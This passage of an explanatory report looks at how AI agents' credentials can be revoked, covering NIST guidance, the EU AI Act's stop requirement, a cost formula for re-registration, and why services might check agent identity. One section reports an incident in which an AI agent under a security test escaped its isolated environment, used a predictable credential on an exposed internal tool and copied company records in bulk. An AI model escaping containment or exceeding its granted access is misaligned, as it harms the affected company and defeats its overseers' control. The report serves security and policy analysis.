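Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper outlines a possible demonstration project and doesn't require anyone to check agents' keys. NIST invited comments on questions including how to issue, update and revoke those keys.

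NIST's 2020 guidance on "zero trust" security comes closer to a check at each action. It advises organisations to judge each access request on its merits, rather than trust it just because it comes from inside their own network. But the guidance predates today's agents, sets no limit on how old a credential's status information can be, and is voluntary for most private companies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses a different problem. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or assessing people's creditworthiness, but would not normally include an agent that buys office chairs.

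The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, put the date back to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires those who build and run a system to be able to stop it. It does not mention the services that receive the system's requests, which would have to check its credentials. An operator could therefore meet the requirement while copies of the agent's tokens still worked elsewhere.

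Other rules set deadlines for related tasks. European data protection law gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, according to Trend Micro. Issuers of website certificates, such as DigiCert, must revoke some faulty ones within 24 hours. Neither deadline starts until somebody knows about the problem, so a similar deadline for agents' tokens would have changed little for Salesloft, which revoked the Salesforce tokens on the day it detected the misuse.

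Adoption is therefore mostly a matter of choice, and the proposals for revoking an agent by name are still drafts.

### Services that cannot tell an agent from a person

Revoking an agent's credential has no effect at a service that doesn't require one. Public web pages are the most obvious example, but private systems can have the same gap. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes an AI agent's intrusion into a company that sells sign-in software, including for agents.

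A security researcher was testing the agent's hacking ability when it escaped its isolated environment. On 25 October it reached one of WorkOS's internal sales tools, which was open to the internet by mistake and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. On 30 October the agent copied records in bulk. An employee noticed the unusual traffic after the copying had ended. WorkOS closed the tool to the public and replaced or revoked the credentials of connected services that day and the next.

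This cut off the agent's route but not the agent itself. The credential it had used did not identify the agent or its operator, so WorkOS had no issuer to notify and no operator to contact. WorkOS learned the agent's origin only because the researcher read its announcement and came forward. The researcher also confirmed having deleted the data, which revocation could not have done.

An agent's access is similarly hard to revoke when it acts through a person's ordinary login. Many agents work in a browser where their user has already signed in, so the seller sees only the user's session and cannot end it without locking out the user too. The Vercel attacker also benefited from being hard to tell apart from the legitimate user. Once the attacker controlled the employee's accounts, revoking Context.ai's token might no longer have been enough.

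One response is for a seller to offer agents a separate interface that accepts only credentials naming both the agent and the person it acts for, like the delegation token that South and colleagues propose. The seller could then refuse the agent without blocking the person's login. Agents will use this interface only if it works at least as well as the website, so they will go back to ordinary logins if it is slower or leaves out half the catalogue.

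This can help even if the seller does not identify every agent on its website. The seller could let any login browse and compare prices, but require either an agent's credential or fresh confirmation from the person before accepting a large order, where a mistake would be costly. However, confirmation annoys customers, and it offers little protection if the agent can also read the seller's messages asking for it.

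### Operators who register again

Revocation ends a credential, but the operator may be able to get another. If a new account costs almost nothing, an operator can treat each revocation as a minor expense. Let v be what the operator gains per hour of abuse, t the number of hours until the issuer revokes the credential and services refuse it, and c the cost of a new identity. Registering again pays as long as:

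v × t > c

An operator that gains $50 an hour and keeps each identity for 12 hours makes $600 per identity, so a $20 registration fee would not deter it. If revocation took effect after 10 minutes, the gain would fall to about $8 and registering again would lose money. Faster detection helps against repeat offenders even if nobody recognises them, but the formula does not cover an operator who wants to cause damage even at a financial loss.

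Binding each credential to a verified person or company raises c instead. In the registry that Blycha and colleagues propose, an issuer could refuse new agents from an operator that had lost its standing. The operator would then have to find or create another legal identity, which takes longer than opening an account. The protection is only as strong as the least careful issuer that services accept, because an operator refused by one issuer can apply to another. To prevent this, issuers would have to share their decisions, which would make a wrongful revocation harder to escape and give central issuers more power.

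Verification also burdens honest newcomers and exposes who is behind each agent. A less intrusive measure is to restrict new identities at first. A seller might accept only small orders from an unfamiliar operator until some have gone well. This lowers v without requiring anyone to reveal a name, but it also slows legitimate new businesses.

Neither measure would have stopped the Drift thefts, because the tokens belonged to a known company in good standing and the attacker did not need to register anything. Identity binding helps with operators who misuse their own credentials. Protecting against stolen credentials requires detection and proof that whoever presents a token is its rightful holder.

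### Why services might refuse unidentified agents

A law requiring every service to ask for credentials is unnecessary if services have their own reasons to ask. When a service knows who operates an agent, it has somebody to complain to and, if necessary, to bill. Salesforce acted on a similar interest when it disconnected Salesloft's products without waiting for proof against each one.

Services have the most reason to check an agent's credentials when they bear the loss. A bank that must refund fraudulent payments has good reason to reject an agent it cannot identify. A chair seller profits from each order and, unless a contract requires it to check, may be in a stronger position in a dispute if it never checked.

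A service also cannot refuse an agent it does not recognise, and few services could investigate every visitor the way Cloudflare investigated Perplexity. Agent credentials are therefore likely to spread first where a service can require everyone to identify themselves, as in payments and software deployment, and last on the open web, where most visitors do not have to.
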